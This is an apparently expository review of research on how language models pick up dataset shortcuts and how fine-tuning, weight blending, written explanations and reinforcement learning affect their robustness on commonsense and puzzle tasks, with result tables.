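Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that filtering a dataset removes either too little or too much. For example, if a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Removing every two-word pattern would prevent that but leave nothing to learn from.

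They also point out that common sense consists largely of associations that usually hold, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A filter that removes such patterns, like the link between "steel" and "harder" in WinoGrande, removes some of what the dataset was supposed to teach.

Newer models can also find cues that the filter missed. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which HellaSwag scores rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model could still answer most HellaSwag questions from the endings alone, despite the adversarial filtering. These results are a reason not to rely on filtering to remove every shortcut, though Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that it removes some.

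### Blending the old and new weights

If fine-tuning makes a model too dependent on one dataset, moving partway back to the original weights might help. The method, called WiSE-FT, needs no further training:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 the fine-tuned model. With LoRA, the blend is simply W + αBA, so a researcher only has to scale down the added matrices.

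The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) blended the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of a model called BASIC-L in equal parts. The blend scored more than 7 points higher than the fine-tuned version on five sets of unfamiliar images and 0.4 points higher on the usual test. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging several fine-tuned models can do better still, also on images.

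There is much less evidence for language models. *Cordyceps@LT-EDI* (2023) blended text classifiers that detect homophobic and transphobic comments in several languages, a task very different from answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) notes that blending only works if the original model can already do the task zero-shot. This condition excludes RoBERTa with an untrained classification head but not a current chat model.

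Staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee robustness, either. Prefix-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged, yet its performance fell about as much as that of full fine-tuning when Ma and colleagues rewrote their questions.

### Training on written explanations

Training a model to explain its answers might make it rely less on spurious correlations. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this on CommonsenseQA in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using six models of 140 to 774 million parameters. They used human-written explanations to train each model to give an answer followed by an explanation, and compared it with one trained to give only the answer.

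To measure reliance on shortcuts, they looked for words that tend to mark the right option in the training data, such as "fountain" and "music", and picked out 372 "hard" test questions in which these words appear in wrong options. The table shows results for BART-large with 1,000 training examples.

| Training target | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.3% | 49.0% |
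| Answer, and why it is right | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Answer, and why the others are wrong | 44.2% | 45.3% |
| Answer, and both explanations | 46.0% | 47.3% |

The differences are only one to three times their standard errors. With all 7,598 training examples, explanations tended to make the smaller models and both T5 models more reliant on shortcuts. Larger models within a family generally benefited more, but all six models are very small by current standards.

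CommonsenseQA may not have been a good dataset for detecting an effect. Ross and colleagues found only 43 such cue words in it, compared with 3,496 in SNLI, and the answer-only model did no worse on the hard questions than on the whole test. The models also wrote the explanation after the answer, so they could not use it to choose the answer, whereas current reasoning models write their reasoning first.

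### Reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that models trained with reinforcement learning handle changed rules much better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

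Llama-3.2-Vision-11B was trained on a card game and a navigation task, neither of which tests common sense. In the card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used directions such as "north" in training and directions such as "left" in the test. The results below are for text input under the new rules.

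| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, single steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced such failures to training prompts that never varied. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the moves always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". Qwen2.5-7B then solved 98% of puzzles with the usual names and none with new ones. But when the prompt asked for moves as numbers and the program accepted only the old words, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old names.

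They then varied the names in training, added written reasoning before the answer, or did both.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Usual names | Letters as names | Mixed symbols as names | Larger puzzles with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 92% | 84% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 73% | 22% | 28% |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97% | 100% | 40% |
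| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 55% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning on varied names and written reasoning beat reinforcement learning in every column. Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original weights or predictions, but this helped less than varying the names.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the amount of data also matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%, and supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did less well. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When supervised fine-tuning used as many solutions, about 138,000 in all, it about matched reinforcement learning, and training on a mixture of solutions from two models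 did better.

Both replies show that a second model can learn much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by imitation. They don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because a model already trained with it on the same task wrote some or all of the solutions in each reply's best supervised training set.

Some of the original gap may be due to format. On MMLU-Pro, one of Hou and colleagues' 12 tests, the model scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. Guessing gets about 10%, so the supervised version must often have failed to give a readable answer. That test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two averages.

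*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduces the result of Chu and colleagues but argues that long supervised training had already damaged the model's performance on unfamiliar versions of the task, and that reinforcement learning then partly restored it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, across several datasets and model families, supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did. But *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's outputs, which could make the model overconfident and less robust.

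The study most relevant to common sense is *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each, to find the best explanation for some evidence. The reward averaged three scores: whether the answer was correct, how much of the evidence the reasoning covered, and whether the reasoning moved from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse.

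They tested the models on 11 tasks missing from training, including aNLI, a commonsense test that requires choosing between two explanations. In one item, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily. The two explanations are that he made a wish on a shooting star and that he made a wish with a penny. A model rewarded only for correct answers chose the star and justified the choice with an invented reflection of it in the water. The model trained with all three rewards chose the penny.

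All four models improved on all 11 tasks, by 7.4 points on average over the untuned models and by 2.7 over models rewarded only for correct answers. Learning the answer format could explain part of the 7.4 points but is unlikely to explain the 2.7, since both sets of trained models had practised the same format. The experiment tests transfer to new datasets and includes an untuned baseline, which most older transfer studies lacked. But it doesn't show how the models would handle a reworded or edited aNLI question.

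### Practised and unpractised changes

Lin and colleagues also provide the clearest test of the objection that models learn only the changes they practise. In Sokoban, the training program named the moves with random words, and the model then handled moves named with letters, numbers and symbols. Because the names kept changing during training, the model could answer correctly only by reading them in the prompt, not by memorising a list of perturbations.

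The benefit did not extend to other kinds of change. When the model trained on answers alone, its accuracy on the larger puzzles with two boxes fell from 19% to 9% when the names varied. The same limit appeared in the card game, where the researchers varied the value of jacks, queens and kings in training. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success with values it had not trained on.

| Training | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 7 | Face cards worth 12 |
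|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed value | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Answers only, varied values | 71% | 70% | 9% |
| Written reasoning, fixed value | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Written reasoning, varied values | 93% | 93% | 90% |

Varying the values in training taught the model to use the value stated in the prompt, as long as the resulting sums involved familiar numbers. With 12, which had not appeared on a card in training, it failed almost as often as before. Written reasoning helped with all three values, even when the value had been fixed in training.

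By analogy, shuffling and relabelling the options of a commonsense test should teach a model to handle options in any order, even with new labels. It wouldn't discourage the model from associating roofs with repairs, because that association points to the same option wherever the option appears. To discourage it, the training data needs pairs of questions where the association leads to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. Training on a perturbation isn't always necessary, though. Abdou and colleagues' RoBERTa became more stable on reworded Winograd sentences after ordinary fine-tuning on WinoGrande.
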